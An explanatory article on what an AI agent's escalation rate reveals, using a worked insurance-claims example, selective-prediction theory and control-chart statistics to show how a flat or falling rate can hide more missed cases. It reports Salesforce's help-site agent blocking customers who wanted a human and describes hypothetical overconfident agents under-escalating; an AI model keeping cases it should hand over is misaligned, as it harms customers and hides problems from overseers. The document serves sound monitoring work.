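# What changes in an AI agent's escalation rate reveal about its safety

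## What an escalation rate is and why it is watched

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that can produce text and also take actions such as looking up a record, sending a message or issuing a refund. The organisations that deploy agents, called operators, seldom let them handle every case alone. An *escalation* occurs when the agent hands a case, or a decision within it, to a human. The *escalation rate* is the share of cases that the agent escalates in a given period. It takes almost no effort to record, and operators often treat it as evidence of quality or safety.

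In August, the business-software company Salesforce (2026) published the second edition of its Agentic Enterprise Index, a report on how customers use its agent platform, Agentforce. Over five quarters, agents handled 170 times more customer service chats than before, while the share they escalated to human staff held steady at 32%. Salesforce presents the two figures together as a sign that trust in agents is deepening and quality has not suffered.

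If agents pass on 32% of chats both before and after a 170-fold expansion, the number of chats that reach human staff has grown 170-fold, and so has the number that the agents keep. The flat rate counts against the worry that agents would hand over a growing share of the work as companies gave them more of it, but it doesn't show whether the chats they kept went well. Salesforce's report that agents solved 7 out of 10 chats without human help may not show this either, because 68% is what remains after subtracting the 32% passed on. In an account of how it monitors the agent on its own help site, Salesforce counts any interaction that ended without a handoff to a human as a resolution, and it separately tracks the customers who confirm that the agent solved their problem. The index's methodology note leaves open whether it uses the same definition of resolution. If it does, the 68% adds no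 information to the 32%.

Salesforce sells the agents, and its sample also makes steady figures more likely. The index covers only businesses that had agents running in every month from February 2025 to April 2026, so it leaves out any company that tried an agent, disliked the results and switched it off. The growth figure is also ambiguous. On the web page for the index, Salesforce describes it as growth in the *share* of service sessions that agents handled. A share cannot exceed 100%, so on that reading agents started with less than 0.6% of sessions, and those early cases may not resemble later ones.

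The first edition, Salesforce's *New Agentic Enterprise Index Shows 119% Agent Growth* (2025), reported that escalations rose from 22% in the first quarter of 2025 to 32% in the second, although five of those six months fall inside the period that the second edition describes as steady. Both statements may be accurate, because the cohorts differ and the earlier one required only six months of continuous activity. But Salesforce attributed the rise to agents becoming better at recognising when a customer needed a person, and a year later it presented the absence of a rise as a sign of trust. In Salesforce's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*, a training unit for people who run its agents, a fictional analyst at a resort tries to reduce escalations. A rise, a plateau or a fall can each be good or bad news, depending on which cases the agents started or stopped escalating.

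### How a case reaches a human

Several different events end with a person looking at a case, and operators often add them into one rate.

An agent may escalate because it is unsure. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a support agent that transfers a conversation to a human when the situation falls outside its routines, when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its proposed reply. An agent can also hand over a single decision and then carry on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that it may still not be stopping at the right moments. Claude Code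 also stopped for reasons other than doubt, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops).

A fixed rule can send a case to a person no matter how confident the agent is. Salesforce instructed the agent on its help site to direct any customer with a question about renewals to a support engineer. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends two such rules. One limits the number of failed attempts, so an agent hands over the case if it still cannot understand the customer after several tries. The other requires human oversight of sensitive or irreversible actions, such as large refunds, until the operator has more confidence in the agent.

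Some operators add a separate checking model, which reads an action before it runs and can block it. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes one at Cursor, a maker of programming software, that blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. When it blocks an action, it first returns an explanation to the agent, which can often find a safer way to proceed. Only a block that reaches a human is an escalation, and about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption of the user. Because the 4% is a share of actions and the 7% a share of chats, an escalation rate means little until its unit is known.

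The user may also ask for a person. Salesforce found that a small percentage of customers open a session on its help site intending to talk to a human, and it began to count them separately from customers whose questions the agent could not resolve. Staff can step in without being asked. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, separates escalations triggered by an algorithm from chats in which a human worker intervened before any trigger. The agent did not hand over the chats in the second group, so an operator has to decide whether to count them in the escalation rate.

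Because the rate combines escalations with different causes, it can change even when the agent's judgement does not. A new rule about renewals raises it overnight, and a more prominent "talk to a person" button can do the same.

### Why operators watch it

Checking whether an agent is right requires labelled data, meaning cases with known correct answers. In most lines of work, an experienced employee establishes those answers by redoing each case. Counting escalations doesn't require this judgement because the routing software records every handoff as it happens.

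The count is also available immediately. Salesforce's *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We're Just Getting Started* describes tracking escalations, errors and response delays in real time, with alerts attached. Tableau, Salesforce's data-visualisation subsidiary, describes a scorecard for the same help-site agent that includes the escalation rate among its 35 measures and refreshes every two hours. Fast updates matter most when an operator changes the agent. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* describes releasing each new version to between 1% and 5% of traffic and watching the escalation rate there, alongside the error rate and customer scores. If a new version suddenly hands over twice as many conversations, the team can find out while nearly all customers are still on the old one.

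Better methods exist, but practitioners have not settled on them. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, surveyed the monitoring of AI systems after deployment through three workshops and a literature review, and reported repeated calls for more guidance on how to do it. In the meantime, the escalation rate is appealing because the routing software already produces it.

### A claims agent in numbers

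In an invented example, an insurer's agent reads each incoming claim, checks it against the customer's policy, and then pays it, refuses it or passes it to a human claims handler. (OpenAI's guide gives home insurance claims as an example of work that suits agents, because it depends on extracting meaning from documents.) The agent handles 10,000 cases a week, and each whole claim counts as one case.

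Of these, 1,000 are *cases that need a human*, meaning that a competent reviewer would have changed or stopped what the agent did or would do. The agent escalates 800 of the 1,000. It also escalates 400 of the other 9,000, which it would have handled correctly by itself. A *kept case* is one that the agent completes without escalating.

| Cases per week | Needed a human | Did not need a human | Total |
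| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalated | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Kept | 200 | 8,600 | 8,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Five quantities follow from the table:

- The escalation rate, per claim, is 1,200 / 10,000 = 12%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of cases needing a human that the agent escalates: 800 / 1,000 = 80%.
- *Escalation precision* is the share of escalated cases that needed a human: 800 / 1,200 = 67%.
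- A *missed escalation* is a kept case that needed a human. There are 1,000 − 800 = 200 a week.
- The *miss rate* is the share of kept cases that are missed escalations: 200 / 8,800 = 2.3%.

Sensitivity and the miss rate both reflect the same 200 missed claims. The miss rate is only 2.3%, but one in five of the claims that needed a human went through without one. Keeping cases that should have gone to a human is called *under-escalation*. The 400 unnecessary escalations also take up handlers' time and attention. Gomes and McPeak observe that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests for approval, a decline known as *alert fatigue*.

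Four more terms help explain which row of the table a claim ends up in. *Confidence* is the agent's estimate, stated or implied by its behaviour, of the probability that it is right. The *threshold* is the confidence below which the agent escalates. With a threshold of 90%, an agent that is 85% sure escalates the case. Where to set the threshold depends on what a mistake costs compared with a review. *Calibration* is the match between the agent's confidence and how often it is right, so a well-calibrated agent is right in about 90 of every 100 cases in which it is 90% confident. *Distribution shift* is a change in the kinds of cases that arrive or in the right answers to them, as when a storm fills the queue with damaged roofs or new policy wording changes what the insurer owes.

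### What the operator cannot see

The insurer would not know every number in the table. Handlers review the 1,200 escalated claims and find out which ones needed escalation, so the insurer knows the top row and can calculate the 67% precision. It knows only the total for the bottom row, 8,800, because nobody has reviewed those claims. Without the split into 200 and 8,600, it cannot calculate the sensitivity or the miss rate. In the records, a claim that the agent paid wrongly looks the same as one that it paid correctly. Some mistakes surface later through complaints, but a customer who received too much money has little reason to complain.

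*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, gives each case *i* a score *s*ᵢ, which is higher when the agent's own work is more likely to be right, and an outcome *u*ᵢ, which records whether it was. The operator accepts the agent's work if the score is high enough and otherwise sends the case to a human. Both values are available in test runs, but in live use the operator generally knows only the score. That is enough to calculate the share of cases sent to review, which depends only on the scores. The success rate among accepted cases also depends on the outcomes, so it can't be calculated from routing data alone.

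Standard dashboards tend to assume success when a conversation's outcome is unknown. Microsoft counts a session as resolved if the agent asks "Did that answer your question?" and the user says yes or does not respond. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, counts every conversation that does not end in escalation as "deflected", including those that end in the bot's default reply. It also offers a stricter measure, which requires, among other things, that the agent understood the visitor's last message. A frustrated customer who closes the window can therefore both lower the escalation rate and raise the count of apparent successes.

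VentureBeat's *Salesforce used AI to cut support load by 5%* reports that the agent on Salesforce's help site at first escalated only 1% of conversations, which delighted staff. Then they read the conversations and found that when customers wanted a human, the agent kept trying to help and got in the way. Bernard Slowey, the executive who led the project, called what they found "terrible". Salesforce made people easier to reach, and the rate rose to about 5%. Customer satisfaction rose as well, according to Joe Inzerillo, the company's chief digital officer. The executives have a product to sell, though they were describing their own mistake. Staff couldn't see the problem from the 1% rate and found it by reading the conversations the agent had kept.

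An experiment can also measure outcomes. The Alibaba study compared customers who dealt with the agent with a control group served only by human workers. In chats that were never escalated, the "retrial rate", a measure of customers having to try again, was statistically indistinguishable from the control group's, although customers gave lower ratings. This is direct evidence about the cases the agent kept, and it required a comparison group and a record of what customers did afterwards.

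Most operators have neither, and they soon have too many conversations to read them all. Salesforce's agent held about 126 conversations in its first week, when Slowey's team could read each one. Nine months after launch, it was averaging 45,000 a week. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people review a sample of the cases that no monitor flagged. For an agent that escalates, this means an *audit sample*, a random sample of the cases it did not escalate. The paper also warns that a monitor can look unchanged from one quarter to the next while different cases reach people.

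## How an agent decides to escalate, and what the rate alone cannot show

Some escalations follow from fixed rules or customers' requests. Others depend on the agent's own judgement of whether it is likely to be right. *Selective prediction*, the study of systems that may decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong, is much older than language models. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces it to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. The first concerned character recognition, where a machine could reject a letter it could not make out instead of guessing.

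### The cost rule

Chow's rule is to decline a case when confidence is below a threshold, which can be calculated from the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right, *E* the cost of an escalation and *W* the cost of a wrong action. Keeping the case has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, because the agent is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Escalating costs *E*. Escalation is therefore cheaper when *E* < (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to

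*p* < 1 − *E* / *W*

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies this rule to language-model agents and proves that, if the agent's confidence is calibrated, no other threshold gives as low an expected cost. Suppose a handler's review costs the insurer $20 and a wrongly settled claim costs $80. The threshold is then 1 − 20/80 = 75%. An agent that is 70% sure of a claim should escalate it, because settling it without review would cost 30% × $80 = $24 on average. At 80% confidence, settling it without review would cost $16 on average, which is less than the cost of the review. If errors cost ten times as much as reviews, the threshold would be 90%.

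The formula assumes that a case the agent handles correctly costs nothing. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a more general ratio, which subtracts the cost of a correct decision from both *E* and *W*. More seriously, it also points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the exact probabilities, which no real system does. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate one for each class of case. For example, if the claims agent tended to be overconfident about thefts, the insurer could require more confidence for thefts than for broken windows.

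### Coverage and error

El-Yaniv and Wiener use two quantities to describe a selective system. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *risk* is its average loss on those cases. For an agent, the escalation rate is 1 minus coverage. If every error counts equally, risk is the miss rate. The claims agent has 88% coverage and 2.3% risk.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measured this trade-off in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their image-recognition network was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it had to label every picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. When they let it decline the pictures where its confidence was lowest, it still labeled 79% of the pictures, with an error rate of about 1% on those.

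The first few refusals removed the most errors. As coverage fell from 98% to 93%, the network would have got about 44 of every 100 additional pictures it declined wrong, going by the published figures. From 85% to 79%, it would have got only about 9 wrong. Chow's theory predicts this pattern, which *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes as diminishing returns. If confidence is calibrated, an agent has a 25% chance of being wrong on a case at a 75% threshold, so 100 more escalations there prevent about 25 errors. At a 95% threshold, another 100 prevent about 5.

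An operator can't always eliminate the remaining errors by escalating more cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and proved that for some distributions of cases, a classifier can guarantee zero errors only by declining every case.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method finds the threshold by testing on labelled examples, so it needs only a score that ranks likely errors below likely successes, not calibrated confidence. The quality of this ranking is called *discrimination*. An agent that overstates its confidence by the same amount on every case can still discriminate well, but a threshold calculated from the consequences of errors and escalations will be wrong for it.

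### When the human can be wrong

So far, we have assumed that escalation carries a fixed penalty and always leads to the right outcome. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) drops that assumption. In their approach, *learning to defer*, the system also takes into account how good the human is at each kind of case. They prove that the older approach is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same everywhere. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on unpigmented tumours. The model should still diagnose those patients itself if the doctor is even worse at spotting such tumours.

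Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that a system designed only to minimise errors should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as it is. If asking also costs something, the threshold becomes *q* − *E* / *W*, where *q* is the probability that the helper is right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives this version for a small AI model that can hand its work to a stronger one, but the same arithmetic applies when the helper is a person. At the insurer, where *E* / *W* is 25%, handlers who are right 95% of the time would lower the threshold from 75% to 70%. If overwork reduced their accuracy to 80%, the threshold would fall to 55%. An agent following this formula would therefore escalate less as its reviewers got worse, and more claims would go wrong even though its decisions were the best available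 with those reviewers.

### What determines the rate

Leaving aside escalations triggered by fixed rules or customers' requests, the escalation rate is the share of cases in which the agent's confidence is below its threshold. It depends on the cases, the confidence estimates and the threshold.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's results show how strongly a system's rate of declining depends on the cases it sees. With a target error rate of 2%, their network declined 15% of the pictures in CIFAR-10. With the same method and target, the network declined 79% in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten. The rate also depends on the system's ability. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, they counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. To keep the error rate among answered pictures just under 2%, an older network had to decline 46%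 of pictures, while a better one declined 41%.

A change in confidence can have the same effect as a change in the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if an agent overstates its chance of being right by a constant amount, it behaves like a calibrated agent with a threshold lower by that amount. With a 75% threshold and a 10-point exaggeration, the claims agent would escalate only when its true chance of being right was below 65%. From the rate alone, the insurer couldn't tell whether this had happened or someone had deliberately lowered the threshold to 65%. Language models often have no explicit threshold, only one implied by their behaviour, and it varies widely from model to model.

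In *Selection with Skills*, Chan reports that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had higher false omission rates, meaning that a larger share of the patients they cleared had the disease. If the radiologists had been equally skilled and differed only in caution, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer cases. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) attributes the pattern to differences in skill. Less skilled radiologists know that a missed case is worse than a false alarm, so they diagnose on weaker evidence, but they still overlook more cases. Skill accounted for 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions and, according to a summary by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. An agent that escalates a lot may likewise do so because it is bad at telling which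 cases it can handle, and it may miss more of the important ones than an agent that escalates less.

### Agents that can ask at any point

A character-recognition machine makes one decision about each letter, but a claims agent may read the insurance policy, look up earlier claims, write to the customer and calculate a payment, and it can ask for help before any of these steps. Shaikh treats this as a problem of *optimal stopping*, which means deciding when to stop gathering evidence and act. Suppose the agent can only hand over now or finish the job alone. Handing over early saves more work, so the confidence threshold for continuing starts relatively high and falls as less work remains. But the agent can also take one more step, which may settle the question and make help unnecessary. The best escalation policy accounts for this option and sets a separate threshold at each step, so an agent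 that is 72% sure might be right to escalate at one point in a claim and to continue at another.

Some questions arise only after an agent starts work. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each programming or database task by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. The number of questions an agent asks therefore depends partly on how thoroughly it investigates.

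Trinh and colleagues measure the share of an agent's questions that were relevant and the share of gaps they covered, because the number of questions alone can be misleading. An agent that asked 50 questions to cover four of five gaps would have wasted 46 of them. On the database tasks, 54% of each model's questions were relevant, but GPT-5.4 covered 23% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 61%.

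The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it, which an escalation rate does not show. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at set points. In one set of short tasks, some instructions left out what the agent was supposed to produce. When agents received that information at the 10% mark, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 78%. It was 50% when the information came at the 30% mark and 39% at the 70% mark, about the same as the 40% for agents that never received it. Timing mattered less in other tasks. Agents failed so often at a set of office tasks that it made little difference, and in programming tasks even late answers helped.

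Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide for themselves when to ask for help, running each model through 100 sessions of the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and succeeded in 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% and succeeded in 11%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The model that asks most often therefore need not be the most successful, but the models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that asking less improves results.

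The choice of unit matters more when a task has many steps. Suppose the agent makes ten decisions on each claim and escalates 1.27% of decisions, each independently of the others. About 12% of claims will then include at least one escalation. If new paperwork raises the number of decisions per claim to 15, the share rises to about 17%, even though the agent treats each decision as before.

### Three ways to fall from 12% to 9%

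For the insurer, which counts whole claims, a short formula shows what can move the rate. It needs one more quantity, the *false escalation rate*, which is the share of cases *not* needing a human that the agent escalates anyway. In the running example this is 400 / 9,000 = 4.4%. Every escalated case either needed a human or did not, so:

escalation rate = (share needing a human × sensitivity) + (share not needing one × false escalation rate)

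For the claims agent, (10% × 80%) + (90% × 4.4%) = 8% + 4% = 12%.

Now suppose the rate falls to 9%, still on 10,000 claims a week. The agent escalates 900 claims instead of 1,200 and keeps 9,100. The table gives three possible explanations.

| Cases per week | Before | (a) Easier cases | (b) Under-escalation | (c) Better discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needed a human | 1,000 | 603 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
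| Needed a human and escalated | 800 | 482 | 550 | 850 |
| Needed a human but missed | 200 | 121 | 450 | 150 |
| Escalated needlessly | 400 | 418 | 350 | 50 |
| **Escalation rate** | **12%** | **9%** | **9%** | **9%** |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 55% | 85% |
| False escalation rate | 4.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| Miss rate | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 1.6% |

**(a) Easier cases.** A spell of mild weather brings fewer complicated claims, while the agent stays the same. With sensitivity at 80% and the false escalation rate at 4.4%, the formula gives an escalation rate of 9% when about 603 of the 10,000 claims need a human. The agent escalates 482 of them and misses 121. Fewer customers receive a wrong decision, but the agent still misses one in five of the claims that need a human. When the weather worsens, the number of missed claims will return to its old level.

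**(b) Under-escalation.** The mix of claims is the same, and 1,000 still need a human, but the agent now escalates only 550 of those, so missed claims rise from 200 to 450. A lower threshold alone would not cause this many misses. If the agent's confidence ranked claims properly, lowering the threshold would first release the claims it was surest about, which are the least likely to need a human. Two-thirds of the original 1,200 escalations needed one, so at most 200 of the 300 released claims would have, but 250 did. The agent must have become more confident about claims it gets wrong, so its discrimination has worsened as well.

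**(c) Better discrimination.** Suppose the insurer gives the agent access to current repair prices, so it no longer has to ask about claims whose only problem was an unfamiliar price. Customers and handlers both benefit, because needless escalations drop from 400 to 50 and the agent catches 850 of the claims that need a human, up from 800. It still misses 150.

All three weeks look the same on a chart of the escalation rate, although the agent misses almost four times as many claims in the worst week as in the best. The rate alone can't determine the three unknowns on the right-hand side of the formula, because it gives only one equation.

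The handlers' findings supply a second equation, but they still aren't enough to tell whether the cases got easier or the agent got worse at recognizing claims that need a human. If the cases got easier, handlers would find that 482 of the 900 escalated claims needed them, and the agent would have missed another 121. Handlers would find the same if 1,000 claims had needed a human and the agent's sensitivity had fallen to 48%, but the agent would then have missed 518. Distinguishing the two requires auditing a sample of the claims the agent kept.

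### How a flat rate can hide a change

An unchanged rate is just as hard to interpret, because two changes can cancel out. Suppose a storm raises the number of claims needing a human from 1,000 to 1,400. If the agent kept its sensitivity of 80%, it would escalate about 1,500 claims, and the rate would rise to 15%. But the agent is overconfident about storm damage, which is unfamiliar, so it escalates only 820 of the 1,400, along with 380 claims it could have handled. The total is 1,200, so the rate is still 12%, even though missed claims have nearly tripled, from 200 to 580.

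An operator can also hold the rate steady by design. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways of setting up a selective system. The operator can assign a fixed penalty to each escalation, as in the cost rule. It can instead cap the error rate on the cases the system keeps and maximize coverage, the share of cases kept, or set a minimum coverage and minimize errors. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the system declines cases whose expected loss is above some threshold. They differ in what stays fixed when the cases change. With a fixed penalty, the threshold stays the same and the escalation rate changes.

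An insurer with enough handlers for 1,200 reviews a week might choose to fix coverage at 88%. After a storm, the agent would have to decide more doubtful claims itself to stay within that limit, so its threshold would fall and its miss rate would rise. The escalation rate would stay at 12%, and the falling threshold would be the only sign of trouble in the routing data.

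## Measuring the rate and telling a real change from chance

A fall in the escalation rate from 12% to 9% can come from a change in the agent, in its cases, or in what the software counts, or it can come from chance. An operator can check for the last two with routing data alone if the log is detailed enough.

### What to record

At ten decisions per claim, the claims agent's rate of 12% of claims corresponds to 1.27% of decisions. Counting sessions gives a third rate if some customers come back for a second session about the same claim. The log for one week might then look like this:

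| Unit | Number in the week | Number with an escalation | Escalation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | 100,000 | 1,270 | 1.27% |
| Session | 14,000 | 1,260 | 9% |
| Claim | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% |

If someone rebuilt the dashboard to count sessions instead of claims, the rate would drop from 12% to 9% even though the agent had not changed.

The unit matters just as much for the two figures Gomes and McPeak give for Cursor, 4% of reviewed actions blocked and 7% of chats interrupted. The checker reviews only a small share of the agent's actions, so it blocks much less than 4% of all actions. Lists of permitted commands and sandboxing (running code in an isolated environment) handle many of the actions it doesn't review.

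If each chat contained ten reviewed actions, each with an independent 4% chance of being blocked, about a third of chats would contain a block. If 7% of chats were interrupted, the agent would then have found another way forward in about four out of five of the chats with a block. Gomes and McPeak don't give the number of reviewed actions per chat, so readers can't convert one rate into the other. They also compare the 7% of chats interrupted with the roughly 40% of actions blocked earlier at some business customers. The 4% would have been a closer match because it is also a share of actions.

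Metrics with similar names can also count different things. Amazon Connect is a contact-centre product from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. In AWS's *AI agent metrics*, "AI Handoffs" counts contacts that went to human agents, while "AI Handoff Rate" also includes contacts that went to "additional support". Dividing AI Handoffs by the number of contacts may therefore not give the AI Handoff Rate.

Each escalation needs a record of who or what started it. On Salesforce's platform, a customer's request for a person triggers a handoff by default, and Salesforce notes that this route bypasses the agent's instructions, so the agent can't collect details first. Operators can also write if-then policies for handoffs. If a new rule sent 200 large claims a week to handlers while the agent's own escalations fell by 200, the total would stay at 1,200, and only a log that separated rule-triggered handoffs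 from the agent's own escalations would show the change.

Counting abandoned cases increases the denominator and so lowers the escalation rate. If another 1,000 customers a week start a claim and leave before the agent decides anything, including them lowers the rate from 12% to 1,200 / 11,000 = 10.9%. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 programming sessions with AI agents, the average session scored 73.2 out of 100 for success. The researchers calculate that the average would be 58.6 if abandoned sessions missing from the data made up 20% of the true total and each scored zero.

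Claims that stay open for days cause a different error by making the latest rate look too low. If a tenth of escalations come more than a week after the claim arrives, a week with a final rate of 12% will at first show 10.8%. The insurer can wait for the claims to close, or compare each week's rate with the rates earlier weeks showed after the same amount of time.

Each case also needs version stamps for the model, prompt, tools and threshold in force when the agent handled it. Amazon Connect treats every combination of an agent's name and version as a separate agent, so users can compare versions. Stamps are also useful for the surrounding software, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, fixed rules drift when a policy or the format of the logged events changes, and models acting as judges drift when the model changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition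 Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers altered models' behaviour by known amounts. Letting a model reason for a few hundred tokens (word fragments) before answering hid most of the alteration, so the log should also record reasoning settings.

### Two counts of Claude Code's stops

In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic counted the agent's requests for clarification separately from users' interruptions. Across 500,000 sessions, both became more frequent as tasks got harder. The agent's requests more than doubled from the simplest tasks to the hardest, rising faster than the interruptions and outnumbering them. A combined total would have shown only that the agent stops more often on hard tasks.

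Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could also mean that people had stopped paying attention, so the higher success rate makes the drop easier to read as good news. But the two figures don't cover the same work, since the success rate is for the hardest tasks only and the intervention figure is an average per session. Claude itself also judged which tasks had succeeded.

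Anthropic warns that the people using Claude Code were changing too. The user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with around 9% for more experienced users. An influx of beginners would lower the average interruption rate even if no user behaved differently. The longest turns, which had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45, became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suspects that new users were part of the reason, and that people returning from the holidays had switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

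Baumann and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, found that users stopped Claude Code more often than it stopped itself, the reverse of Anthropic's result. In their SWE-chat data, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it wrote. The developers had volunteered to have their sessions on public projects logged, so they may not be typical. The users' figure also depends on what counts as an intervention, and rises to about half of all turns if it includes corrections they typed after a turn had ended. An operator can't safely treat either study's rate as normal for its own agent.

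### How far the rate moves by chance

Even when nothing about the agent or its cases changes, the number of escalations varies from week to week, just as the number of heads varies between one series of coin tosses and the next. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this variation. For a rate *p* over *n* cases, it is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a rate of 12% and 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.32 percentage points.

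A *control chart*, a tool that grew out of Walter Shewhart's work in the 1920s, plots the rate for each period between two limits, usually three standard errors above and below the baseline. If the baseline is right and the cases are independent, chance alone puts a point outside the limits about once in 370 periods. For the claims agent, the limits depend heavily on how many cases each point covers:

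| Cases behind each point | Standard error (percentage points) | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 (one week) | 0.32 | 11.0–13.0% |
| 1,430 (an average day) | 0.86 | 9.4–14.6% |
| 200 (one type of claim on one day) | 2.30 | 5.1–18.9% |

A fall to 9% is clear in a week's total, where it is more than nine standard errors below the baseline. Among 200 water-damage claims on a single day, the same fall means 18 escalations instead of 24, which is well within the limits. The insurer needs about 1,060 claims per point for an even chance that a fall to 9% puts a point outside the limits, and about 2,000 for a 90% chance.

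With fewer than 66 claims per point, the lower limit is below zero, so even zero escalations would not raise an alarm. Salesforce offers a dashboard that tracks the share of sessions escalated in five-minute intervals. If claims arrived evenly around the clock, the claims agent would receive about five per interval. A chart this fine can show a breakdown that suddenly sends every case to a human, but not a gradual fall in the escalation rate.

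The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the rate is stable unless the operator knows how large a change the chart could miss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a behavioural test that, whenever it finds no drift, reports how large a change it could have missed. An operator can do the same with a confidence interval. If the agent escalates 24 of 200 claims in a day, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 8% to 17%.

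The limits also have to widen when fewer cases arrive. *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) plots monthly averages of a long-term blood-sugar measure for children at a diabetes clinic. Far fewer children than usual came in during April 2020, the first month of Denmark's Covid-19 lockdown. That month's average was above the upper limit on a chart that ignored the number of patients, but within the limits when they were adjusted for it.

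### When the limits are too narrow

The standard-error formula assumes that every case has the same chance of escalation and that one case doesn't affect another, but neither assumption is quite true in practice.

Many businesses have a weekly cycle. Suppose the insurer's customers file mostly simple claims at weekends. The agent gets 1,700 claims each weekday and escalates 12.7% of them, but gets only 750 each weekend day and escalates 8%. The rate for the whole week is still 12%. But the lower limit around that baseline is 8.4% for a day with 750 claims, so an ordinary Saturday would trigger an alarm more often than not. The insurer can compare Saturdays with Saturdays, or plot whole weeks. A seven-day rolling average, which Anthropic used for its turn lengths, also smooths out the cycle. However, the usual alarm rules assume that points are independent, and consecutive points in this average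 share six days of data.

Whole weeks differ as well, because of weather, holidays or a tool fault that sends hundreds of claims to handlers in one afternoon. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) notes that interactions with language models also depend on one another, since users adapt to earlier answers and tools create feedback loops. If the underlying rate typically varies by half a percentage point from week to week, limits based on the standard error alone are too narrow. Larger samples narrow the limits further. With a million cases a week, they would be only a tenth of a point from the baseline, and most weeks would fall outside them.

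*Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes a common correction. The analyst first expresses each week's rate as a number of standard errors above or below the baseline, then takes the average difference between consecutive weeks, ignoring its sign, and divides it by 1.128. The result is about 1 if chance is the only source of variation and larger if there are others. Multiplying the width of the limits by this number corrects them. With half a percentage point of extra variation, the number for the claims agent would be about 1.8, and its weekly limits would be 10.2% and 13.8%. A fall to 10.5% would no longer be outside the limits, though a fall to 9% still would be.

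### Slow drift

An ordinary control chart treats each week separately, so it is slow to detect a small change that lasts. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the weekly deviations together. To watch for a fall, the insurer takes each week's shortfall from the expected 1,200 escalations, subtracts a small allowance for chance, and adds the result to a running total that cannot go below zero. A common choice is to set the allowance at half a standard error and the alarm at a running total of five standard errors. One standard error is about 32 claims, so the allowance is 16 and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 162.

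| Week | Claims escalated | Shortfall from 1,200 | Shortfall minus 16 | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,210 | −10 | −26 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,185 | 15 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,160 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 | 1,172 | 28 | 12 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,150 | 50 | 34 | 70 |
| 6 | 1,165 | 35 | 19 | 89 |
| 7 | 1,141 | 59 | 43 | 132 |
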